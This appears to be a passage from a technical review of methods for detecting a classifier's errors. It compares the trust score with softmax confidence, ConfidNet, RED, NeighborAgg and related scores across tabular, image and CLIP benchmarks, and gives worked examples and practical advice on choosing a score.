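The trust score can catch a smaller share of errors as a classifier improves, because it finds an error when the labelled neighbours contradict the classifier, and training can fix most of those errors. As an invented example, suppose a half-trained network makes 200 errors in 1,000 predictions, and the nearest neighbours indicate the right class for 150 of them, or three quarters. After more training, the network makes only 40 errors. Training has fixed most of the errors that the neighbours would have caught, so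 they indicate the right class for only 10 of the remaining 40, or one quarter.

Qiu and Miikkulainen ran a much larger test, on 125 UCI datasets. For each one, they trained a small neural network with two hidden layers on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with new random splits. They ranked eight scores by how well each detected the network's errors. Their proposed method, RED, which learns a correction to MSP, came first. MSP had a mean rank of 2.93 and the trust score 3.92, where 1 is best.

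The trust score's rank also varied far more between datasets than MSP's, with a standard deviation of 2.45 against 0.89. It ranked best on several datasets and worst on some others, and Qiu and Miikkulainen call it "a rather unreliable choice". A developer who knew in advance which kind of dataset they had could get better results from the trust score than its mean rank suggests.

### Where the trust score wins

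Their appendix reports average precision, a version of AUPR-Error, for each dataset. The trust score had higher average precision than MSP on about 40% of the datasets that have a result for both. The gap is often large, and on more than a third of the datasets it exceeds 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of classes makes a clear difference:

| Classes | Datasets | Share on which the trust score beat MSP |
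|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | about 30% |
| 3 to 9 | 51 | about 40% |
| 10 or more | 16 | about 70% |

Sixteen datasets is not many, and three of them describe the same plant leaves in different ways. Some of the other results are close to meaningless, since the smallest dataset has ten examples and therefore only two test examples per run. But the pattern is just as clear if we keep only the nine datasets with more than 10,000 examples:

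| Dataset | Classes | MSP | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income, from census answers) | 2 | 0.411 | 0.328 |
| connect-4 (board positions) | 2 | 0.390 | 0.326 |
| magic (telescope signals) | 2 | 0.355 | 0.294 |
| miniboone (particle physics) | 2 | 0.361 | 0.190 |
| nursery (nursery school applications) | 5 | 0.448 | 0.074 |
| statlog-shuttle (space shuttle sensors) | 7 | 0.318 | 0.547 |
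| pendigits (digits written with a pen) | 10 | 0.362 | 0.684 |
| chess-krvk (chess endgames) | 18 | 0.523 | 0.715 |
| letter (printed letters) | 26 | 0.461 | 0.785 |

MSP wins on all five datasets with at most five classes, and the trust score wins on all four with at least seven.

One likely reason the number of classes matters is that it affects whether the trust score can flag an error when the nearest examples also belong to the wrong class. With two classes, the classifier must then have predicted the same wrong class as those examples, so the trust score is above 1 and the error looks like a safe prediction. With 26 classes, the classifier might read a Q as an O while the nearest examples are Gs. The two wrong labels differ, so the trust score is below 1 and the error is easier to spot.

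The trust score's usefulness also depends on how accurate the neighbours are. Suppose that, with two classes, a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 predictions right and a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same stored examples gets 800 right. The trust score is below 1 when the two disagree, and exactly one of them is then right. Since the classifier is right 150 more times overall, it must be right in 150 more of the disagreements than the nearest-neighbour classifier. Even if the nearest-neighbour classifier is right on all 50 of the classifier's errors, it also disagrees with 200 correct predictions, so at most 20% of the predictions with a trust score below 1 are errors. If the nearest-neighbour classifier also got 950 right, 50% of them would be errors.

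Nearest-neighbour classifiers tend to do well on letters and digits, where examples of a class look much alike. They do worse at predicting who earns a high income, because people with similar census answers often belong to different income classes. If 30% of the people in some region of the data belong to the other class, the nearest example will come from that class about 30% of the time, largely by chance. MSP is steadier there because the network has learned from many examples at once. This would explain why the trust score did worse than MSP on adult and on most of the two-class medical and credit datasets, but it is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on each dataset and checking whether that accuracy predicts which score does better more reliably than the number of classes does.

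There are exceptions in both directions. The nursery dataset contains every possible combination of answers to eight questions exactly once, so each application has many neighbours that differ from it in only one answer, which can be enough to change the outcome. The network learned the rule almost perfectly, so most of its predictions that differ from the neighbours' labels are probably correct. That would explain the trust score's low result of 0.074. But a table of finished tic-tac-toe games also contains only a few discrete values, and there the trust score got a perfect 1.000 against 0.538 for MSP. Categorical features alone are therefore not a reason to reject the trust score.

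The number of features is a less reliable guide to choosing between the two scores than earlier work suggests. Jiang and colleagues, Qiu and Miikkulainen, and other researchers suggest that the trust score fails when there are many dimensions, but it beat MSP on 10 of the 19 datasets with at least 50 features, a better record than on the rest. It won on all seven of those 19 datasets that have ten or more classes. On one of the seven, semeion, a set of handwritten digits with 256 pixels each, the trust score got 0.704 and MSP got 0.527. On musk-2, a two-class chemistry dataset with 166 features, the trust score got 0.083 and MSP got 0.372. The pixels of a digit are strongly related, so semeion probably has far fewer than 256 underlying dimensions, and distances should still work in that case.

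Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between these results and the original ones. If the trust score beats MSP on 40% of datasets, the chance that it wins on five random ones is about 1%. The choice of datasets may be part of the reason. The only dataset that Jiang and colleagues used to study the effect of accuracy contains handwritten digits, and the trust score won easily on all three sets of handwritten digits in the larger test. Jiang and colleagues also used cross-validation to choose the share of isolated examples to remove, while Qiu and Miikkulainen ran Google's program with its default of no filtering. Filtering might well help when classes overlap, because isolated examples do the most damage there. Finally, two of the three original classifiers were not neural networks. One of them, logistic regression, can't follow a curved boundary between classes, so labelled neighbours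 may provide more information that the classifier lacks.

### Images

Jiang and colleagues, who proposed the trust score, were the first to report that it may provide little or no improvement over the network's confidence on images. They tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks whose accuracy ranged from 70% on CIFAR-100 to 99% on MNIST. They describe CIFAR-100 as essentially a negative result. They give these results as curves without summary figures, so we can't tell how large the differences were.

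Corbière and colleagues supplied figures in 2019, using networks of the same designs and Google's program. They added a simpler network for MNIST, with one hidden layer. In a longer version of the work, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, averaged the results over five runs and gave the spread between them. The table shows AUPR-Error in per cent, where higher is better:

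| Data and network | MSP, 2019 | Trust score, 2019 | MSP, 2020 | Trust score, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 37.7 | 52.2 | 47.3 ± 1.7 | 52.1 ± 1.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 35.1 | 35.9 | 36.1 ± 3.6 | 33.5 ± 3.8 |
| SVHN | 48.2 | 43.3 | 46.2 ± 0.5 | 44.8 ± 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 38.1 | 48.4 ± 0.7 | 41.8 ± 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 66.8 | 71.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 0.5 |

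The trust score's strongest result was a gain of 14.5 points over MSP on MNIST with the simple network, but this shrank to 4.9 points in the later version. The trust score hardly changed, while MSP rose from 37.7% to 47.3%, so the 2019 figure for MSP was probably unusually low. By AUROC, the two were practically tied on this network in 2020 (97.4% for the trust score and 97.3% for MSP).

The results on the two MNIST networks fit the earlier finding that the trust score adds less to a better classifier. Judging by the published AURC figures, the simple network got about 2% of the digits wrong and the convolutional one about 1%. The trust score helped with the simple network but made no clear difference with the convolutional one.

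On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the trust score does worse than MSP by margins too large to be due to chance. In the 2019 test on CIFAR-10, a user who wanted to keep 95% of the correct predictions would also have accepted 47.5% of the errors with MSP and 55.7% with the trust score. Zhu and colleagues report the same low result for the trust score on CIFAR-10, but they copied it from the 2020 version, so it isn't a second test.

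The trust score did worst on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network has to classify every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Its AUROC was 68.3%, against 84.4% for MSP. The test was rather unfair because every training pixel is a potential neighbour, and Corbière and colleagues could store only a small random sample of them. But a developer with the same task would face the same limit.

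Tests on medical images also gave no reason to switch from softmax confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) used the same network design to compare nine scores, including the trust score, on six datasets, among them breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. None consistently beat softmax confidence, even those that take many times as much computing. The trust score could have won on one of the six datasets, but a developer could not have counted on it. In a large comparison of confidence scores by Jaeger and colleagues, plain softmax confidence did best overall.

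### Can the choice of features explain the conflicting results?

Qiu and Miikkulainen got a different result on CIFAR, where the trust score had a higher AUPR-Error than MSP. They trained ten networks for each task and computed the trust score from the logits. On CIFAR-10, the trust score's AUPR-Error was 48.7% against 47.0% for MSP with VGG16, and 51.1% against 48.7% with a wide residual network. On CIFAR-100, it was 72.6% against 71.8%.

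These gains are small, and the spread between runs was often larger than the gain. On VGG16, for example, the standard deviation was over 2 points for both scores. Because both scores used the same ten networks, a test on the paired differences might show a more reliable gain, but the published significance tests only compare RED with the other scores. On CIFAR-100, entropy reached 72.9%, slightly better than the trust score, and it needs no stored examples. Even if we treat the gains as ties, the results are very different from the losses of 5 to 7 points that Corbière and colleagues found.

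Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that the features are responsible, because Corbière and colleagues used a higher-dimensional feature space. The published results partly support this. On CIFAR-100, the three results for MSP are within a point of each other (72.0%, 71.3% and 71.8%), although one of the networks was a VGG19 and the others were VGG16s. The trust score got 66.8% in both of the earlier tests and 72.6% with the logits. On CIFAR-10, the results for MSP differ by at most 3 points, while those for the trust score range from 38.1% to 48.7%. If the networks had made different kinds of errors, we would expect the MSP results to change too, so it seems more likely that the trust score was computed differently.

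The main evidence against this explanation is that Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between the layers they tried. But those layers were all at the very end of the network, where the classes are already mostly separated, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with raw pixels or earlier layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that layers closer to the output generally work better, which is easier to reconcile with the image results if the claim also covers raw pixels and earlier layers.

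Their conclusion of "little or no improvement" is also compatible with a gain of one or two points in AUPR-Error, which would be hard to see on a plot. So the 2018 results and those of Qiu and Miikkulainen may not conflict, and only the large losses need an explanation.

The choice of features may explain why the tests' results differ, but nobody has isolated its effect. The tests also differed in the number of training images and the training method, and possibly in which examples they stored. A proper test, which would need little compute, would take one trained network, compute the trust score from the pixels and from every layer, and compare AUPR-Error on the same errors.

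Distances between logits can add information to MSP, even though MSP comes from the same logits. MSP, entropy and the logit margin ignore which class each logit belongs to, so none of them changes if we swap the logits of two classes the classifier didn't predict. The swap can change the trust score, because that score compares the logits with those of labelled examples.

Suppose we have stored one example of each of three classes, with these logits for cat, dog and truck: 7, 3 and 0 for the cat, 4, 7 and 0 for the dog, and 0, 0 and 9 for the truck. The network then classifies two new pictures as cats:

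| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Distance to the cat | Distance to the nearest other class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 3.61 (dog) | 2.55 |
| 6, 0, 4 | 0.88 | 5.10 | 7.81 (truck) | 1.53 |

Both pictures have the same MSP. But the network often gives cats a small probability of being dogs and rarely gives them one of being trucks, so the second picture is an unusual cat and gets a lower trust score. This is useful if predictions on unusual cats are wrong more often; otherwise it only adds noise to the ranking. The small gains on CIFAR suggest that the logits contain some useful information of this kind, but not much.

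### Language models and large vision models

There is much less evidence for newer models. The head-to-head tests above date from 2018 to 2022 and none involves a language model, so they don't show which score is better at finding the errors of a current language model or a large vision model. Kaur and colleagues computed trust scores for ImageNet in 2025, but they used them to build better prediction sets rather than to rank errors.

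One practical difficulty with the trust score is that it requires labelled examples, which the user may not have. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, can sort pictures into classes that the user describes in words. It measures how similar a picture's features are to those of each description and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, so the user gets an MSP without labelling any pictures. To compute a trust score, they would first have to collect labelled pictures of every class, and with only a few per class the distances would be noisy.

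Work on detecting errors in vision-language models starts from softmax scores. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its confidence measure because it is the most common choice, and tries to improve the training rather than the measure. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) has a similar title to the 2018 trust score paper but proposes its own method, which uses a second image model alongside CLIP.

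Its results show how much the choice between scores computed from the model's outputs alone can matter. The entropy of CLIP's probabilities had an AUROC of 84.9% on photographs of flowers and 89.3% on pets, while the largest logit had 74.9% and 75.4%. These gaps are several times the 3-point difference in AUROC between MSP and the trust score on CIFAR-10, so with a model like CLIP it makes sense to compare the output-based scores before building anything that needs labelled neighbours.

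Readers should also check which "trust score" a recent paper uses. *TRUST* (2025) computes its "TRUST score" by adjusting the input in small steps to fit the predicted class better, then measuring how similar the network's features are before and after. Unlike the 2018 score, it doesn't use distances to labelled examples, so a good result for it is not evidence that the 2018 score works.

The original trust score might suit a language model that sorts text into fixed classes. Suppose a company uses one to send customer emails to 30 departments. It has many classes and years of correctly sorted emails to use as labelled examples. It can also turn each email into a feature vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. This setup resembles the tabular datasets on which the trust score did well, but that is only an analogy, so the company would have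 to test the score.

### A rule for choosing

If the classifier outputs probabilities, MSP should be the default. It takes essentially no extra computation, and it was rarely among the worst scores in the tests above. For a neural network on images, the evidence gives little reason to try anything beyond MSP and other scores computed from the logits, such as entropy and the logit margin. A developer who wants to try the trust score on images should compute it from the logits or the layer just before them.

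For a table of measurements, computing both scores is worthwhile, especially with ten or more classes. With two classes, the trust score is unlikely to be the better one, but it did beat softmax confidence on about 30% of those datasets, sometimes by a lot. Running a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same features gives a quick check. If it is far less accurate than the original classifier, it will be the one that is wrong in most of their disagreements, and the trust score will probably do badly. If the two are about equally accurate, the trust score has a better chance. This check follows from the arithmetic for two classes and fits the trust score's wins on letters and digits, but nobody has tested it as a way to choose a score.

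The developer should make the final choice by comparing the scores' selective risk on held-out examples from the task, at the coverage they plan to use. If those examples include only 30 errors, a single error can change AUROC by 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between the two scores on CIFAR-10. If resampling the examples changes which score does better, the data can't show which is better, and MSP is the better choice because it is simpler.

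If the classifier outputs only a label, MSP is unavailable, so the choice is between the trust score and no score. The trust score will usually be better than nothing, since its AUROC was well above 50% even in its worst result here, 68.3% on street scenes. The developer should still test it on their own data before relying on it.

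## Learning a better score or combining several

A developer with labelled examples can check where the classifier gets them wrong and train a second model on those errors. The second model can learn a new score or combine existing ones, such as the trust score and MSP.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues built ConfidNet around the true class probability (TCP), the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. In the earlier example, the classifier gave a picture probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck. The MSP is 0.844 whatever the picture shows, but the TCP is 0.844 if it shows a cat and 0.114 if it shows a dog.

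A TCP above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, because the other classes' probabilities then total less than 1/2 and none can exceed the true class's. With K classes, a TCP below 1/K guarantees an error. The K probabilities average 1/K, so some other class must have a probability above 1/K.

When the TCP is between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction can be either correct or wrong. For example, with three classes and a TCP of 0.4, the prediction is correct if the other probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they are 0.5 and 0.1. With two classes, 1/K is 1/2, so TCP completely separates correct predictions from errors, except for exact ties.

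Computing TCP requires the true label, so ConfidNet, a second network, estimates TCP from the input. The guarantees hold only for the actual TCP, so a prediction with an estimated TCP of 0.6 can still be wrong.

Even a perfectly trained ConfidNet would not always rank predictions well. It learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and TCP, so the best it can do is output the average TCP of inputs that look the same to it. With two classes, if the classifier has an MSP of m and a chance q of being right, that average is

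qm + (1 − q)(1 − m)

For a very confident classifier, this is close to q, which would give the ideal order. With m = 0.99 and q = 0.7, it is 0.696. But with m = 0.6 and q = 0.9 it is only 0.58, so the prediction that is more likely to be right gets the lower score. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) objects that ConfidNet assumes an overconfident classifier, which not every classifier is, and these examples support that objection.

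To build ConfidNet, the developer first trains the classifier and freezes it. The developer then trains five new layers to predict TCP, as a number between 0 and 1, from the activations of the classifier's penultimate layer. Finally, the developer copies the classifier's earlier layers and trains the copy together with the new layers. The original classifier stays the same, so its predictions don't change, but every input has to pass through two networks, which doubles the computation.

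On CIFAR-100, Corbière and colleagues got an AUPR-Error of 73.6% with the copy and 71.3% without it, the same as MSP.

### Too few errors to learn from

A network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly gives ConfidNet few errors to learn from. The developer could use held-out examples instead, where errors are more frequent, but there are usually far fewer of those examples. Corbière and colleagues tried both in 2020, holding out 10% of the examples for the second version. The table shows AUPR-Error in per cent:

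| Data and network | MSP | ConfidNet, from training examples | ConfidNet, from held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 47.3 | 59.7 | 38.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 36.1 | 45.5 | 31.9 |
| SVHN | 46.2 | 48.6 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

The version that learned from training examples beat MSP every time. The held-out version lost to MSP on the first three rows, where the networks are so accurate that the held-out tenth of the data contains very few errors. For example, a network that gets 99% of MNIST right makes about 60 errors on 6,000 held-out digits.

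CIFAR-100 is different because the network classifies 95.56% of its training pictures correctly but only 65.96% of the held-out ones. It therefore makes about 1,700 errors on the 5,000 held-out pictures, nearly as many as the about 2,000 it makes on the 45,000 training pictures. The two versions did about equally well on this dataset.

When errors are scarce, it also helps to learn from TCP rather than only from whether each prediction was right. With a right-or-wrong target, a narrow miss with a TCP of 0.45 and a confident mistake with a TCP of 0.001 both count as 0. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, ConfidNet scored 49.9% with TCP as the target and 48.0% with the right-or-wrong target.

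Other researchers have had less success with ConfidNet. In Qiu and Miikkulainen's test of eight scores on 125 small datasets, its mean rank was 6.13, far behind MSP at 2.93. On three tables of measurements, Xiong and colleagues found that it beat MSP every time when the classifier was logistic regression and lost every time when it was a random forest or a small neural network. One possible reason is that logistic regression is too simple to memorise its training data, so it makes plenty of typical errors there, while a random forest may make almost none.

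### Correcting MSP with a Gaussian process

RED, which ranked first in Qiu and Miikkulainen's test, keeps MSP and learns how much to add to it or subtract from it. For each labelled example, it subtracts the MSP from 1 if the classifier was right and from 0 if it was wrong. The result is called the residual. A correct prediction with an MSP of 0.9 has a residual of 0.1, and a wrong one with the same MSP has a residual of −0.9.

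A Gaussian process then predicts the residual of a new input from the residuals of similar examples. RED measures similarity twice, once between the inputs' features and once between their full lists of softmax probabilities, and adds the two. The correction is

k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

where r lists the known residuals, k* holds the similarities between the new input and the examples, K holds the similarities among the examples, and σ² allows for noise. (I is the identity matrix.)

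Suppose there is a single stored example, which the classifier got wrong with an MSP of 0.9. Its similarity to itself is 1, and σ² is 0.25. A new input with a similarity of 0.8 to it gets a correction of 0.8/1.25 × (−0.9) = −0.58, so an MSP of 0.95 becomes a score of 0.37. If the similarity is 0, the correction is 0 and the score stays at 0.95.

This fallback probably explains why RED rarely does worse than MSP, which is its most attractive property. On the 122 datasets where Qiu and Miikkulainen could compare the two by average precision for errors, RED was significantly better on 87 and never significantly worse. By AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one. RED's mean rank among the eight scores was 1.39. A Gaussian process without RED's correction to MSP had the worst mean rank, 6.59, so starting from MSP seems to be essential.

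The fallback is only partial. RED adds the two similarities, so an input with very unusual features still gets a correction if its softmax probabilities look like those of known examples.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RED raised AUPR-Error by 1.6 to 3.8 points over MSP. Like ConfidNet, it needs errors to learn from. Qiu and Miikkulainen give it the classifier's validation examples as well as the training examples, and note that it can't be used if the classifier gets all of them right. An exact Gaussian process would need the similarity of every pair of examples, which is 2.5 billion numbers for 50,000 pictures, so RED uses an approximation.

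### Learning from neighbours and outputs together

The trust score summarises an input's neighbourhood with a hand-chosen formula, the ratio of two distances. NeighborAgg, the method of Xiong and colleagues, learns a formula from data instead. For each of the C classes, it finds the input's K nearest training examples from that class and converts each distance d into a similarity, e^(−d). A small neural network takes these C × K similarities and the classifier's C probabilities, and outputs a new probability for every class. The reliability score is the new probability of the class that the original classifier picked.

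The small network learns from validation examples and can have many weights. With 26 letters and ten neighbours per class, the part that handles the similarities has 26 × 260 = 6,760 weights. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would have 10 million, far too many to learn from most validation sets.

The table shows some of the results as AUPR-Error in per cent:

| Data | Classifier | MSP | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
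|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letters | logistic regression | 61.3 | 86.9 | 97.2 |
| Printed letters | small neural network | 39.6 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Satellite measurements | small neural network | 40.3 | 41.9 | 57.8 |
| Credit card defaults | small neural network | 34.2 | 26.6 | 35.6 |
| MNIST | image network | 46.7 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | image network | 54.4 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

NeighborAgg beats MSP in every row, by margins ranging from 1.4 points on credit card defaults to over 35 on letters with logistic regression. The credit card data has two classes that probably overlap a lot, and the trust score also tends to do badly on data like that.

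A simpler method can achieve some of these gains. On the letters data with a small neural network, temperature scaling alone, which fits just one number to the validation examples, raised AUPR-Error from 39.6% to 52.7%, half of NeighborAgg's improvement.

The image results also start from a weak baseline. MSP had an AUROC of only 90.5% on MNIST, compared with 97% and 98% on the two MNIST networks of Corbière and colleagues. The trust score beat MSP by wide margins here, unlike in most earlier tests on images, probably because a neighbour-based score had more room to improve on MSP with these networks than with better ones.

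To test whether NeighborAgg needs both the neighbours and the classifier's outputs, Xiong and colleagues trained a version on each alone. The full method beat both versions on all seven tabular datasets they tried, in one case by 8.8 points. On the satellite data, it tended to give less weight to the classifier for classes where it relied more on the neighbours, with a correlation of −0.90.

Because the small network learns to predict the true class, NeighborAgg is itself a second classifier, and it may be the better of the two. If so, it might make sense to adopt its answer when the score is low. An AUPR-Error of 97.2% on the letters suggests that NeighborAgg predicts the right letter in most of the cases that logistic regression gets wrong, and a developer with that result should probably replace the logistic regression.

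### Distances to past successes and past errors

Heng and Soh also use neighbours, but they group them differently. The trust score compares classes, while Heng and Soh compare successes with errors. They run the classifier on the labelled training examples and sort these by whether the classifier got them right, whatever their class. In its simplest form, their score for a new input is

log v − log u

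where u is the distance to the kth nearest example that the classifier got right, and v is the distance to the kth nearest one that it got wrong. In practice they average the logarithms over the k nearest examples in each group, with k at 25.

The two groupings can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented cases below, the classifier predicts A, and k is 1:

| Nearby examples | Trust score | Heng and Soh's score |
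|---|---|---|
| B at distance 1 (classified correctly), A at 2 (correctly), an error at 4 | 1/2 = 0.5 | log(4/1) = 1.39 |
| A at distance 1 (misclassified), A at 2 (correctly), B at 4 (correctly) | 4/1 = 4 | log(1/2) = −0.69 |

In the first case, the input is closer to B than to A, so the trust score is low. But the classifier classifies nearby examples well, perhaps because it has learned a rule that the distances don't capture. In the second case, the neighbours support the label A, but the classifier has already misclassified an almost identical example.

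The score approximates the ratio that the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies as optimal. If k examples out of N lie within a distance r of a point in D dimensions, the density there is roughly proportional to k/(N r^D). Dividing the density of correct examples by the density of errors gives

p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≈ (N_w / N_c) × (v / u)^D

where N_c and N_w are the total numbers of correct and wrong examples. Both totals and D are the same for every input, so ranking by log v − log u gives the same order as ranking by this estimate. The estimate becomes exact only with unlimited examples in both groups, and a good classifier leaves few in the second. Heng and Soh also offer a version that summarises the features of each group with bell curves, one per class, and measures distances to their centres.

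Their best scores add a multiple of the logit margin to the distance score. They justify the sum by proving that two optimal scores remain optimal when added, provided that the densities combine in a particular way. This justification is limited, because two scores that were optimal for the same classifier and data would already rank every input in the same order, and adding them would change nothing. The sum can only help because at least one of the scores is not optimal.

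The table shows AURC multiplied by 100, where lower is better. "Combined" means the nearest-neighbour score plus the logit margin. The shifted sets mix ordinary ImageNet pictures with altered or unusual ones.

| Model and test data | MSP | Logit margin | Distance score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 9.08 | 4.83 | 4.60 | 3.98 |
| CLIP, with newly collected photographs | 9.39 | 5.27 | 4.99 | 4.36 |
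| CLIP, with sketches | 12.3 | 6.84 | 7.55 | 6.13 |
| CLIP, with blurred or noisy pictures | 15.1 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| CLIP, with paintings and other renditions | 2.00 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 0.77 |
| CLIP, with pictures chosen to be difficult | 2.29 | 1.59 | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| CLIP, with objects in unusual positions | 8.87 | 7.73 | 8.52 | 7.14 |
| EVA, ImageNet | 3.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 2.31 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 9.67 | 8.61 | 15.3 | 8.48 |
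| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews from a shifted test set | 13.9 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 13.8 |

With CLIP, the combined score is the best of the four on all seven image sets. The distance score alone beats the logit margin on only three. Sorting the examples into successes and errors clearly matters, since the plain distance to the nearest training examples had an AURC of 10.5 on ImageNet, worse than MSP.

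The MSP figure for CLIP may be worse than it needs to be. CLIP normally multiplies its similarities by about 100 before the softmax, but the variant of MSP that Heng and Soh use for CLIP usually skips this step. For two classes with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, the multiplication makes the first about 22,000 times as probable as the second, instead of 1.1 times. If Heng and Soh skipped it, the probabilities of the 1,000 classes were nearly equal and ranked the predictions poorly. The logit margin avoids this problem because rescaling the similarities doesn't change how it ranks predictions.

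The gains are much smaller for the other models. On ResNet50, the distance score is far worse than MSP, and the better of the two combinations, which uses the bell curves, only improves on the logit margin from 8.61 to 8.33. When the test set includes sketches, plain MSP is the best score for ResNet50. On Amazon reviews, adding MSP to the bell-curve score gives the best result, lowering AURC from 12.2 to 11.9 on ordinary reviews and from 13.9 to 13.6 on shifted ones. The classifier for these reviews predicts how many stars a reviewer gave, and if four-star and five-star reviews often read alike, no score could find many of its errors.

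CLIP may benefit most because it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. It misclassifies about 20% of ImageNet images, so the 1.28 million training images should contain roughly 250,000 of its errors, and these should be typical of its errors on new images. ResNet50 and EVA were trained on those labels, so their errors on the training images are rarer and less typical. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distance score worked much better for EVA than for ResNet50.

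The method can work with few labels. With 0.1% of the ImageNet training images, or about one per class, CLIP's combined score had an AURC of 4.81, about the same as the logit margin alone. It improved to 4.58 with 1% of the images and 4.17 with 10%.

The distance score doesn't use the logits, so it could also be an alternative to the trust score for a classifier that outputs only a label. The developer would need to get feature vectors from another source and check that the score works with them.

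### Moving the input until the network is confident

The score in *TRUST* needs no labelled examples but does need full access to the network. It is based on the idea that a large network's training examples form many small, tight clusters in feature space, and that a prediction is more reliable when the input lies near the centre, or mode, of a cluster.

Finding the real clusters would be expensive, so the method changes the input itself. It searches for a small change Δx that makes the network more confident in the class it has already predicted, by minimising

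cross-entropy loss of the predicted class + λ × (sum of the absolute changes to the pixels)

The second term keeps the change small. The score is the cosine of the angle between the network's features before and after the change. It is 0.996 if the features turn by 5° and 0.5 if they turn by 60°.

This procedure doesn't ensure that the altered picture lies near any real training examples. Small changes to a picture can make a network very confident in a wrong class, so the search might end at a point that doesn't resemble any cluster. It's safer to read the score as a measure of how far the network's features have to move before the network becomes confident.

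On CIFAR-10, the 60% of pictures with the highest scores had an accuracy of 99.65%, against 92.06% for all pictures. The AURC was 0.011. *TRUST* compares this with several other methods but not with plain MSP, so it's hard to tell how much the extra work improved the results. Corbière and colleagues reported an AURC of 0.0127 for MSP on CIFAR-10 with a slightly less accurate network. The normalised AURC works out at about 0.10 for both.

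The strongest evidence for the score comes from a network trained with LogitNorm, a method that limits overconfidence. On that network, the score lowered AURC from 0.009 to 0.006 and reduced errors among the 8,000 most trusted pictures from about 118 to 63. The result on ImageNet is much weaker. For 100 selected classes, with an error rate of 14.4%, the AURC was 0.11. That is about 0.75 on the normalised scale, closer to a random order than to a perfect one.

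*TRUST* reports that the search can take several seconds per picture on a GPU, which is too slow for real-time use. At five seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take about 14 hours. The search could probably be much shorter. The researchers allowed 10,000 steps per picture, but after ten steps the accuracy on the 80% of pictures with the highest scores was already 98.01%, against 98.19% in the main results. They also found that the score works less well with small networks, and they tested it only on images.

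### When a combination is worth its cost

A new method should have to beat the best score that requires no labels, training or storage, and that score is often not MSP. The logit margin is one such score, and switching to it accounts for 83% of CLIP's total AURC improvement on ImageNet, from 9.08 to 3.98. The distance score then lowers the remaining AURC by 18%. For EVA and ResNet50, the best combination improves on the logit margin by only about 3%.

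On CIFAR-10, the network that Corbière and colleagues used misclassifies roughly 880 of 10,000 pictures. If the user sets the cut-off to keep 95% of the correct predictions, about 430 of those errors pass with MSP and about 395 with ConfidNet. Whether 35 fewer errors justify twice the computation depends on how serious an error is. They might in a hospital, but hardly in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

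The developer should also consider using the labels or computing to improve the classifier, since that prevents errors as well as helping to find them. EVA, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, has an AURC of 2.33 using only the logit margin, well below the 3.98 of CLIP's best combination. A learned score therefore makes the most sense when the developer can't change the classifier, for example because another company supplies it or a regulator has approved it.

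If the classifier can't be changed and there are plenty of known errors, RED is the safest of these methods for tabular data because it rarely did worse than MSP. For a model like CLIP, Heng and Soh's combination has the best evidence, but the developer has to choose the logit margin's weight for each model. The weight they used with the nearest-neighbour score ranged from 0.05 for the reviews to 10 for CLIP.

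A learned score also uses up labelled examples that the developer needs for testing. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 100 errors on 2,000 held-out examples. If the developer trains the score on half of those examples, only about 50 errors remain for testing it, too few to reliably detect a gain like ConfidNet's 0.9 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10.

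## Checking the scores on data unlike the training data

When a hospital buys a new scanner, its classifier starts receiving data that differ from the training data. We need to separate three kinds of difference, because a reliability score has to do something different for each.

Inputs from the training classes can look different from the training examples, as when a skin lesion classifier receives pictures from a new camera. Many of its predictions will still be right, so the score has to rank the right ones above the wrong ones. An input can also belong to a class that doesn't occur in the training data. Any label the classifier gives it is wrong, so the score should be low for every such input. Someone may also alter an input to deceive the classifier, often by changing the pixels so little that a person wouldn't notice. The attacker looks for changes that raise the probability the classifier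 assigns to a wrong class, so the classifier's confidence is a particularly bad guide for these inputs.

### What happens far from the training data

The trust score approaches 1 for inputs far from every class. In the earlier worked example, without the stray point, the input (100,100) is 140.0 from class A's square and 132.9 from class B's. If the classifier predicts B, the trust score is 140.0/132.9 = 1.05. For (1000,1000), it is 1.005.

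The two distances grow without limit, but they never differ by more than 7.07, because every member of each class has a member of the other within 7.07 of it. If the predicted class is at distance *a* from the input, the trust score is therefore within 7.07/*a* of 1.

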